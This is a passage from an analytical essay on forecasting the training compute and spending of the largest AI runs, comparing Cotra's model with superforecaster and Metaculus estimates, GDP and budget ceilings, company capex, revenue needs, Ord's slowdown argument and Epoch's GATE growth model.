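Any further scoring requires knowing how much compute the largest runs used, which has become harder to find out. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, so outsiders could calculate its compute. For closed models, they have to guess. In the 2025 re-run, Crox inferred the sizes of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the prices the companies charged for using them. Developers have since added large but undisclosed amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks, and the formula does not account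 for it.

No public estimates of training compute exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Their training runs are probably among the largest, so a trend fitted to the known runs may show a slowdown only because these are missing. Someone scoring Cotra's forecast of slower growth after 2025 could then judge it correct, although nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

Company budgets give only a rough idea of what the largest training runs cost. Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, or roughly 6% of the $7 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. Another company, or OpenAI in another year, might put half of its compute into a single run. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, so a run would cost $2.5 billion at a 5% share and $25 billion at a 50% share. Both exceed the $1.4 billion on Cotra's path for that year, which suggests that her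 spending forecast is now too low. But the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, which is too wide a range to distinguish annual growth of 4.2 times from 1.9 times, because a year at one rate instead of the other changes the size of a run by little more than a factor of two.

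## Comparing trend forecasts with independent forecasters

The record since 2020 cannot show what will happen by 2050, but people who had no part in building Cotra's model can make their own estimates for that year. Asking them when transformative AI will arrive reveals little about compute, because they might disagree with any part of her model. A more precise method is an input-swap test, which keeps the model's structure, replaces some of its inputs with outsiders' estimates, and recalculates the result. Replacing the inputs one at a time shows which of them matters most, though not whose estimates are right.

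### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts on existential risks such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their forecasts until 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

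Three of the questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model. They concerned the lowest price of computing speed, the amount spent on compute for the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training image classifiers. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each question. Fewer experts answered, and only five or six of them specialised in AI, so Hadshar based the main comparison on the superforecasters. The growth rates below come from the superforecasters' median forecasts for different years.

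| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025, revised in 2022) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute needed, through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

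The superforecasters were more cautious than Cotra about prices and far more cautious about spending, but they expected faster algorithmic progress. They expected spending on the largest run to start at $35 million and double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050, compared with $510 billion in Cotra's forecast.

### Which input moves the result

Cotra's model, with her original inputs, gives a probability of about 46% that someone can afford enough compute for transformative AI by 2050. Hadshar found that using the superforecasters' medians instead reduces this to about 20%. The probability falls from 8% to 3% for 2030 and from 78% to 60% for 2100. Cotra's overall median date in 2020 was 2050, and the new inputs would move it to about 2090.

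Hadshar also tried the ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The most aggressive case combined their 5th percentile for prices with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithms, and gave 32% by 2050. The most conservative case gave 7%. It is unlikely that all three inputs would land at the same extreme, yet even the aggressive case stayed below Cotra's 46%. Among the tournament's inputs, only the experts' most aggressive set gave a higher figure, 51%.

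Hadshar identifies spending growth as the largest cause of the difference. The worked example from the first section shows why. The table below replaces the example's price and spending paths separately. Like the tournament comparison, it uses the 2024 forecasts as starting values for 2025.

| Inputs | Spending in 2050 | FLOP per dollar in 2050 | Training compute in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | $510 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10³² |
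| Superforecasters' prices only | $510 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Superforecasters' spending only | $275 million | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | $275 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 × 10²⁸ |

Changing prices alone reduces compute in 2050 by a factor of about 9, while changing spending alone reduces it by a factor of about 1,900. Spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale, with slower spending growth contributing slightly more than the lower starting level.

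Together the two changes reduce physical compute about 16,000-fold, but the probability falls only from 46% to 20%. Cotra's estimates of the compute needed span more than 20 orders of magnitude, so a reduction of about four leaves many of the lower estimates within reach. The superforecasters also expect faster algorithmic progress, which partly offsets the reduction. Forecasters whose probabilities differ moderately can therefore disagree enormously about compute.

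### Where the questions did not match

None of the tournament questions covered exactly the quantity that Cotra used. The price question left out the discounts that large buyers receive. It also covered ordinary computing speed on a widely used processor, so forecasters had no reason to include the gains from chips designed for deep learning, which lower Cotra's prices in the near term. According to Hadshar, the long-term difference seems to come mostly from disagreement between Cotra and the forecasters about how likely new technologies, such as optical computing, were to make chips much cheaper.

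The spending forecasts were for different years, 2024 and 2025, and Cotra's figure allowed for the higher cost of unreleased models. The tournament's rules counted such models too, but the forecasters' written arguments didn't discuss them. Multiplying the $35 million by her factor of two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, close to her conservative figure but far below her main forecast. The difference between the doubling times is more robust. Cotra's 2.5 years describes the start of her path, before spending reaches its ceiling, while the superforecasters' 8.4 years is an average up to 2050. Even averaged over the whole period, though, spending on the worked path doubles every 2.8 years.

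The algorithm questions are the least comparable. The superforecasters estimated progress on one narrow task, image classification, up to 2030, whereas Cotra estimated progress towards a general system up to 2100. To test whether this mattered, Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.7 years, to match the allowance Cotra seemed to have made for harder tasks. The model's results barely changed.

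The new results also do not represent what the superforecasters believed about AI. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by that year was 3.75%, where transformative AI was defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. They presumably rejected other parts of her model, such as its compute requirements, or doubted that compute alone would be sufficient. Their answers were also not fully consistent, since they gave a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they gave for 2070.

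### The same inputs in a second model

A swap might exaggerate an input's importance because of how one model works, so it helps to repeat the test on another. Hadshar repeated it on Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023. This model estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between an AI model's performance and the compute used to train it. Its default inputs extrapolate past trends and do not represent the overall views of Epoch's staff.

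With the default inputs, the median date for transformative AI was 2036, and the probability of it arriving by 2050 was 70%. The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to 2065 and lowered the probability to 38%. The experts' inputs moved the median to 2052 and lowered the probability to 49%. These figures are averages of five runs, since the model's random sampling makes the results vary slightly. Growth in spending again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

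Epoch's range for spending growth did not overlap with the superforecasters' or the experts', though the intervals are not strictly comparable. Epoch's 80% interval ran from 34% to 91% a year. The superforecasters' range, from their median 5th percentile to their median 95th, was 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' was 5.7% to 19.5%.

The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but slower progress than Epoch's trends implied. An independent forecast can therefore look bold or cautious depending on which model it is compared with.

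### Metaculus's forecasts to 2122

A second group forecast training compute at almost the same time. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) describes the online forecasting platform's project to forecast 30 measures of human progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, including the compute used in the largest AI training run. A public tournament attracted an average of 19 forecasters per question. At least ten "Pros", chosen from the most accurate 2% of the platform's users, also answered the compute question and explained their reasoning.

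Metaculus published the medians as charts. According to its written summary, the Pros expected training compute to double about every ten months, or grow 2.3 times a year, for at least the next few years. For 2023, they thought it likely, but not certain, that someone would release a model larger than Minerva, a Google language model from 2022. They knew that OpenAI was expected to release GPT-4 that year. For 2025, they saw no sign of growth slowing, though they allowed that scaling up by many more orders of magnitude could be difficult.

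Their reasoning for later years resembles Cotra's. They expected limits on the cost and length of training runs eventually to slow growth in compute to the rate at which hardware gets cheaper, starting anywhere between 2025 and 2040. As an illustration, suppose training compute starts at GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and grows by a factor of 2.3 a year until the slowdown, then by 1.35 a year, which was one Pro's estimate of growth in price-performance. The largest run in 2052 would use about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP if the slowdown starts in 2025, and about 10³³ if it starts in 2040. These figures are not Metaculus's medians, but they show that forecasters who agree on the shape of the path can still differ 3,000-fold in the result. Cotra's path for 2052 lies inside that range, while the path from the tournament's superforecasters is far below it.

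The Pros considered their forecasts for 2122 highly uncertain, but the forecasts did not differ much. The more optimistic ones were mostly based on continued exponential growth, though the Pros recognised that economic and physical limits might make growth level off. Some mentioned a calculation that the mass of the universe could perform about 10⁹⁰ operations per second, a limit too high to affect any ordinary forecast.

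The incentives were also weaker at long horizons. Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the one-year forecasts and another $8,000 on the three-year ones. For the later years, it could only reward good comments, from a $4,000 pool. Its rules also treated the compute question as ambiguous if humanity went extinct or no longer had a developed society, so forecasters had no reason to lower their compute estimates to account for the risk of a catastrophe. Some teams in the other tournament cited that risk as a reason chip prices might stop falling.

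### How both groups were overtaken

The superforecasters' median estimate of $35 million for 2024 proved too low within months. Epoch's Direct Approach model already used an estimate of $60 million for 2023. A later Metaculus question, *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following years*, had resolved at $178 million by October 2024. That was five times the superforecasters' median and two and a half times their 95th percentile of $70 million.

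Their forecast for 2050 has failed too, at least for spending. It was for the largest amount spent on a single run by the end of that year, so one expensive run at any earlier date can exceed it. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5 cost $400 million, which is already above the $300 million median. The upper end of the forecast range implies about $1 billion by 2050, roughly what Grok 4 cost at $3 per hour of chip time. At the median forecast growth rate, the first $1 billion run would not have happened until about 2065.

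The superforecasters did not directly forecast training compute for Cotra's model, but multiplying their forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar gives about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year. At that rate, the largest training run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP around 2030, by which time Epoch AI projected that more than 200 models would have passed that level. The largest run doesn't match Grok 4's training compute until about 2037.

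Metaculus's forecasters were closer. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, six weeks after the report, and Grok 4 came out 28 months later. If compute had doubled every ten months from GPT-4, the largest run would have used 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is about 3.6 times higher, which implies a doubling time of six months. This test favors the forecasters because it starts from the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released when they made their forecasts.

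Forecasts on the live Metaculus question later caught up with Epoch's estimates. An archived copy of *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large AI training runs* has a community median of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, probably for 2023, equal to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. In July 2025, Metaculus was displaying 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. But forecasters can revise their answers while a question is open, so late agreement shows that they followed the news and is only weak evidence of their foresight two years earlier.

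Price forecasts are harder to score because the result may depend on how prices are calculated. In 2023, Hadshar compared the forecasts with Epoch's estimate of current FLOP per dollar and judged both Cotra's revised figure and the superforecasters' too low. But at the earlier example's rental price of $2 an hour, a dollar buys 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which equals the superforecasters' median. Estimates that use peak speeds and spread the purchase price over a chip's life can be several times higher. The recent trend is clearer. Epoch estimates that FLOP per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, so prices have halved every 1.7 years, faster than either Cotra or the superforecasters expected.

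### Why they were too cautious

The tournament teams' written rationales explain much of the error. In the rationales Hadshar quotes, the lower spending forecasts usually started from the cost of recent projects and applied a modest multiplier. One team thought that costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others pointed to budget cuts at Meta and Google, or to research suggesting that language models would soon run short of training text. One rationale included a prediction that GPT-4 would not be much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from early 2022. Some forecasters used hardware data so old that they unknowingly predicted future prices above current ones.

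Secrecy made current training costs a poor starting point. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament closed, so the model had probably started or even finished training while the teams were still revising their forecasts, but they did not know what it cost.

There were also good reasons to distrust the trend. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. One team calculated that the largest experiment of 2021 would have needed to cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion to keep up. GPT-3 had cost only about $4.6 million. If the trend had continued to 2023 or 2024, the cost would have reached $200 billion, more than any company's budget. The team was right that this trend had broken, but spending then began growing quickly again from a lower level.

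The forecasters were not fully independent of Cotra or of each other. Some of the higher forecasts of spending in the tournament explicitly followed Cotra's reasoning about company budgets and large national projects, so part of the agreement with her came from reading her report. Metaculus forecasters' most common habit was to cite each other's comments and revise towards them. Ten people who share sources and arguments can all make the same mistake, so a narrow range among their forecasts is weak evidence that they are right.

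### What remains untested

The failures so far concern the level of spending more than its growth over the next 25 years. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025, as Cotra forecast, but spending then doubled only every 8.4 years, the largest run in 2050 would cost about $8 billion. At the superforecasters' prices, that would buy 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 29 times what their original inputs give but about 550 times less than on Cotra's path. Correcting the starting level removes only about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

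Several of the forecasters' reasons for expecting slow growth could still be right. Some thought developers might build AI from many separately trained parts, so total spending could rise while each run stayed small. Others expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for larger budgets, or thought runs longer than a few months would remain impractical. These arguments don't depend on a training run costing $10 million. But they imply growth of about 9% a year, far below the 3.5 times a year that Epoch measures for training costs. A slowdown that large would have to begin soon to keep the largest run near $8 billion in 2050.

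## Checking projected spending against budgets and GDP

Forecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated how fast spending on training runs would grow, but the actual growth rate can't last for 25 years. If the cost of a run started at $1 billion in 2025 and multiplied by 3.5 every year, it would exceed the annual output of the United States by about 2034. The simplest economic test of a compute forecast converts the projected compute into dollars, sets a limit on what anyone could pay, and finds when the projected cost exceeds that limit.

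### The crossing time

If spending grows by a factor g each year and GDP by a factor h, then spending as a share of GDP grows by g/h. A share that starts at s reaches s × (g/h)ᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to a ceiling share c and taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(c/s) / ln(g/h)

The $1 billion run was about 0.0033% of a US GDP of $30.5 trillion, so spending on a run would have to grow 305-fold relative to GDP to reach 1%. If spending grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and GDP by 3%, that takes ln(305)/ln(3.5/1.03), or 4.7 years, reaching 1% around 2030. For a forecast stated in FLOP, the growth factor of spending is the growth factor of compute divided by that of price-performance.

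The time needed to reach the ceiling depends on its logarithm, so the ceiling's exact height matters little when spending grows fast. Doubling it to 2% of GDP delays the crossing by only seven months. The growth rate matters much more. At the rate in Cotra's forecast, 1.41 times a year, the same run takes about 18 years to reach 1% of GDP, and doubling the ceiling adds more than two years.

Comparing projected spending with budgets and GDP gives an upper limit on how long a trend can last. Spending can stop growing long before then, as happened with the first trend that critics tested this way.

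### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, first published in 2018 as *AI and Compute*, estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems since 2012. Compute for the largest runs had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.4 months (roughly tenfold a year). OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but concluded that absolute limits were still far away because the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

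They were much closer than that comparison suggests. If compute grows tenfold a year and chips don't get cheaper, spending rises from $5 million to $1 trillion in 5.3 years.

A month after the trend was published, Carey (2018) calculated in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long anyone could afford to sustain it. He started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including experiments before the final run, and assumed that computing prices fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He found that the US government could sustain the trend for five to six years if it were willing to spend 1% of GDP, or $200 billion, on one experiment. A large technology company could sustain it for 3.5 to 4.5 years if it were willing to spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. (The formula gives 4.5 to 5.5 years for the government. Carey made a small error when he combined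 the growth of compute with the fall in prices.) New hardware that made computation a further 1,000 times cheaper would add only three or four years. Including that possibility, his range was 3.5 to 10 years, which put the end of the trend between 2022 and 2028.

Carey described these figures as upper bounds. He also noted that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a congressional committee he expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. By Carey's figures, no company could have afforded to continue the trend for all five years.

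Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the test with more recent prices. At Google's rental rates for its own AI chips, the model that the trend predicted for the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. They then compared later points on the trend with famous scientific projects:

| Benchmark | Cost | Date the trend passes it |
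|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| Apollo programme, one year at today's scale | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | the whole economy | June 2026 |

The last date moved only to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and perhaps already had.

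Training compute has fallen below the projected trend. The trend was estimated to reach just over a million petaFLOP/s-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2021. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released more than a year later, used less than a quarter of that. Extended to July 2025, the trend gives about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

Both analyses were right that the trend would end, but budget ceilings did not end it. Training runs fell behind the trend when they cost a few million dollars, less than a thousandth of Carey's ceiling for companies. Lohn and Musser expected future progress to rely more on algorithms and specialised applications, but compute, by Epoch's measure, kept growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year. That was less than half the old rate but still fast enough to reach the same ceilings within about a decade.

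### Capital spending at five US firms

The best current series for total spending comes from company accounts. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together build most AI data centres.

| Year | Combined capex | Change on previous year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
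| 2022 | $155 billion | | 0.6% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% | 3.4% |

The shares are approximate. They divide the firms' worldwide spending by one country's GDP. That spending includes warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, but the series omits xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. The 2026 column relies mostly on the firms' own guidance. No firm had issued guidance for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, lease commitments and revenue targets.

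Amazon and Alphabet have raised their 2026 spending guidance since the table was compiled. Amazon now plans to spend $220 billion, $20 billion more than the table shows (Fortune, July 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). Alphabet now expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion, up from $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, July 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*). Updating only these two figures brings the 2026 total to about $795 billion, or 2.5% of GDP.

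If capex starts at 3.4% of GDP in 2027 and grows at its 2025 rate of 1.69 times a year, while GDP grows 3% a year, it reaches 10% of GDP after ln(10/3.4)/ln(1.69/1.03), or 2.2 years. That is early in the 2030 forecast period and long before the dates of interest in multi-decade forecasts. Reaching 10% takes 3.2 years at the slower growth rate estimated for 2027, and 1.7 years at the rate forecast for 2026.

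Ten percent of GDP is an arbitrary figure, but it would be an extraordinary amount. Wachter and Wachter project that all private fixed investment in the United States, including houses and factories, will be under 18% of GDP in 2027. Some people in the industry expect spending on this scale. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of infrastructure spending across the industry reaching multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. If spending grew 1.69 times a year, it would reach $1.8 trillion in 2028 and $3.1 trillion in 2029.

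### Compute growth at the ceiling

Once spending can grow only as fast as GDP, growth in compute comes almost entirely from cheaper hardware, as on Cotra's path after 2042. If spending grows 3% a year and price-performance improves at Epoch's recent rate of 1.49 times a year, purchases of computing capacity would grow 1.53 times a year (1.03 × 1.49). Before the ceiling, with spending growing 1.69 times a year, they would grow 2.5 times a year. Over ten years, annual purchases would increase about 10,000-fold at the faster rate and about 70-fold at the slower one.

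The slowdown is larger for the biggest training runs, whose compute has been growing about fivefold a year. On a log scale, growth of 1.53 times a year is nearly four times slower. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, similarly projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, the amount of scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years.

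Neither the compute stock nor the largest run would slow down immediately. When purchases have been growing fast, the stock contains few old chips, so each new year's purchases are large compared with it. If purchases had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and growth suddenly fell to a factor of 1.53, the stock would grow by a factor of 1.9 in the first year, 1.7 in the second and 1.65 in the third, ignoring chips that owners retire.

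A developer can also put more of the existing chips into one run. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way, so that share could grow at most 40-fold. The crossing-time formula also applies here, with installed capacity in place of GDP. If capacity grows 2.3 times a year, as Epoch AI projects, and the compute used in the largest run grows 4 to 5 times a year without the run getting longer, one run would occupy every AI chip in the world after about five to seven years. The trend would stop well before then because the chips are also needed for other uses.

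### Choosing the ceiling

Every date above depends on the chosen spending ceiling. The usual ceiling for a single run, 1% of GDP, comes from wartime and Cold War projects, but analysts read the same history differently. Carey puts NASA's spending at the height of Apollo at about 0.5% of GDP, based on a budget of $4.5 billion in an economy of $815 billion. Lohn and Musser use 2.2%, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. Carey's source puts the Manhattan Project at nearly 1%, but that figure compares three years of costs with one year of GDP, so the average for a single year was closer to a third of that. A fourfold disagreement about the ceiling changes the date when projected spending reaches it by about seven months on OpenAI's old trend and by more than four years on Cotra's path.

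The governments behind these projects also did not need a financial return, so investment booms are a closer comparison for private companies. Wachter and Wachter report that US telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. AI spending has already passed that share, so it would have been wrong to treat it as a ceiling. British railway building reached roughly 7% of national income in the 1840s. On the 1.69-fold path, the five firms' capex would reach that share about a year and a half after 2027. But these peaks only show how much investors chose to spend, and both booms ended in heavy losses, so it isn't clear whether spending at those levels was sustainable even then.

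AI might also raise the ceiling by making the economy larger. If GDP grew 20% a year instead of 3%, the five firms' capex would still reach 10% of GDP in 3.2 years, only one year later. Spending would stay below the ceiling indefinitely only if GDP grew as fast as spending, by 69% a year. Carey similarly argued that the 2018 trend could last much more than a decade only if economic output started growing tenfold a year. Measuring capex against world GDP, which is roughly four times US GDP, delays the crossing by a little under three years.

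A more serious difficulty is that total capex covers much more than one training run. Data centres also answer users' requests and run experiments, and the chips last for years. Epoch AI projects that the cluster for the largest model of 2030 would cost about $200 billion to buy, close to 1% of US GDP in 2025, while the amortised cost of developing the model would be billions. These figures are consistent if the chips last several years and the run takes a few months. For example, a three-month run on a $200 billion cluster that lasts four years uses up one-sixteenth of the cluster's value, or $12.5 billion. The 1% ceiling would start to limit spending around 2030 if applied to the cluster's purchase price, but would leave room for more than 20-fold growth if applied to the cost of this example run.

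If the cost of a single training run grows from $1 billion in 2025 at the 3.5 times a year Epoch measured, it will reach about $500 billion in 2030. That is much higher than the projection in *AI in 2030*, and the run would need a far larger cluster. At least one of these projections must be badly wrong, but it is hard to tell which because the cost of today's largest runs is uncertain.

Company budgets are no firmer a limit. Carey's $20 billion ceiling on private spending was reasonable when it equalled a large company's research budget, but eight years later Amazon alone plans to spend more than ten times as much on capital projects. CNAS (2024), a Washington security think tank, judged that companies the size of today's technology firms could pay for about a million times the effective compute of GPT-4, though much of that increase would come from better algorithms.

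Firms can also spend money they haven't earned yet. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Oracle will spend $105 billion on capex in 2027, more than the $90 billion of total revenue the company expects that year. Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing programme in February 2026 to help cover the difference. Microsoft's signed leases that have not yet begun more than doubled in value, from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. Borrowing of this kind lets firms spend more than any ceiling based on current income would allow, but only while lenders expect AI revenue to repay them. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow in proportion to their spending.

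### How much revenue the spending needs

A revenue test compares spending with the income that has to pay for the chips, rather than with GDP. If the assets last five years and investors require a 10% annual return, each dollar of capex must bring in about 26 cents a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. The five firms' capex from 2024 to 2026 comes to $1.36 trillion, so it would need to earn around $360 billion a year. This somewhat overstates what AI must earn, because buildings last longer than five years and part of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

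The two leading laboratories have a combined revenue run rate of about $105 billion a year, based on August 2026 reports in The Business Times (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*) and Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). That is less than a third of the $360 billion, and the laboratories also have their own running costs. However, the five firms earn money from AI in other ways, such as better-targeted advertising and cloud services for other customers, and they rarely report this income separately.

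Revenue has been growing faster than capex, so the gap could close. Epoch AI found that the leading laboratories' revenues had been tripling each year. If this continued, it calculated, they would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, the same order of magnitude as the investment needed for the largest models of 2030. It argued that this investment could be justified if AI automated a significant share of the economy's tasks, since a large rise in productivity would be worth trillions of dollars.

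How long revenue takes to catch up with the required income depends heavily on how fast revenue grows. The required income is 3.4 times the two laboratories' revenue, and adding the 2027 estimate to the total multiplies the requirement by 1.8 in a year. If the requirement keeps growing at that rate and revenue triples every year, revenue catches up in about two and a half years. If revenue only doubles every year, it takes nearly twelve years, which is probably longer than lenders would wait.

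Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertainty about returns leads investors to expand in steps, releasing products and observing revenue before they commit to more spending. This makes spending less likely to hit a limit suddenly, but it also ties compute growth more closely to revenue growth. Revenue can't triple every year for long either. Starting from $105 billion, it would equal a tenth of US GDP in a little over three years.

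### Ord's case for slowing from 2027

Spending could also level off because more compute stops being worth its price. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, made this case in a series of essays, which he and Tremlett opened to questions in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He argues that steady improvements in AI have required exponentially growing compute, which nobody can supply forever. He thinks pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is already giving smaller practical gains. He estimated that developers could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it equalled that of pretraining, and then about tenfold again. After that, much of the remaining improvement would have to come from test-time compute, which users pay for with every answer.

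In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a chart from METR to calculate what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. METR measures the length of the tasks agents can complete by how long those tasks take a person. At the task lengths where they were cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more at the longest tasks they could manage. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, and failed at half of them. The models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord concluded that part of METR's trend toward longer tasks reflects spending that few customers would find worthwhile. He called this moderate evidence. The chart covered only a few models, and he suspected that its prices for OpenAI's models were several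 times too high.

Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026" in AI progress, with the boost from scaling falling to about half its former strength. He did not expect companies to stop buying compute, but a company that gets less from each additional chip has less reason to keep multiplying its budget. The five firms' plans for 2026 and 2027 show no sign of slower spending growth yet, though the period he had in mind has not begun.

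In the discussion, Ben West raised OpenAI's answer to this argument. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both tripled each year, and claimed that more compute makes better products, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute. Ord doubted that compute's effect on products could explain such a close match. Model performance improves only slowly with compute, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if tripling compute always tripled revenue. He thought revenue probably determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If he is right, compute can grow faster than revenue only while lenders are willing to cover the difference.

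Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that high costs at release don't last. In April 2025, a model needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. By December, a newer model needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by about a factor of three over those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given task generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also thought that Ord had too little data to estimate the returns to reinforcement learning, since he had to read them off a few published charts with unlabelled axes.

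Even according to this reply, new capabilities are expensive at first. Falling prices make it easier to sell last year's capabilities, and the revenue could fund further investment, but falling prices do not show that the next training run will be worth several times the cost of the last one. Epoch also warned that its price trend might partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than in real use.

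*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a response on LessWrong, accepts the budget ceiling. If AI investment becomes a stable share of GDP, hardware still improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 3 times, so effective compute grows 4.2 times a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. This is a good reason to expect AI progress to continue after spending levels off, but it doesn't support a forecast of physical compute, which would grow little more than 1.4 times a year. If algorithms improve only 1.5 times a year, as in Crox's conservative scenario, a tenfold gain in effective compute takes 3.1 years. Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing compute, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI reports some evidence for this link. If it holds, a ceiling on spending would slow algorithmic progress too.

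## Growth models that derive compute investment

Comparing projected spending with a budget requires choosing a ceiling, and that choice can change the result by years. A growth model doesn't need an assumed ceiling because it calculates spending. People in the model economy can consume what they produce or invest it, and they invest in compute as long as the future return is worth more to them than the consumption they give up. A trend forecast that includes far more spending than these people would choose is probably too optimistic.

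In March 2025, Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), the most detailed model of this kind. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) set out its equations in *GATE*. In the model, investment buys compute, which better algorithms turn into effective compute. Effective compute automates tasks, which raises output, and part of that output funds more investment.

### How the model chooses spending

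GATE has no companies, investors or markets. An imaginary planner, who knows exactly how AI will develop, divides the world's output each year among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. The planner also decides how much compute goes to training AI systems and how much to running them. The aim is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β − n)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt

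Here c is consumption per person and n is population growth. The discount rate β, 5% a year by default, measures how much less the planner values later consumption. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

On the best path, the last dollar invested must return β + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The required return is about 8% if consumption per person grows 2% a year and 34% if it grows 20%, because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to save. The higher required return reduces investment in a boom, but in GATE the gains from automation outweigh this effect.

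### What a dollar of investment buys

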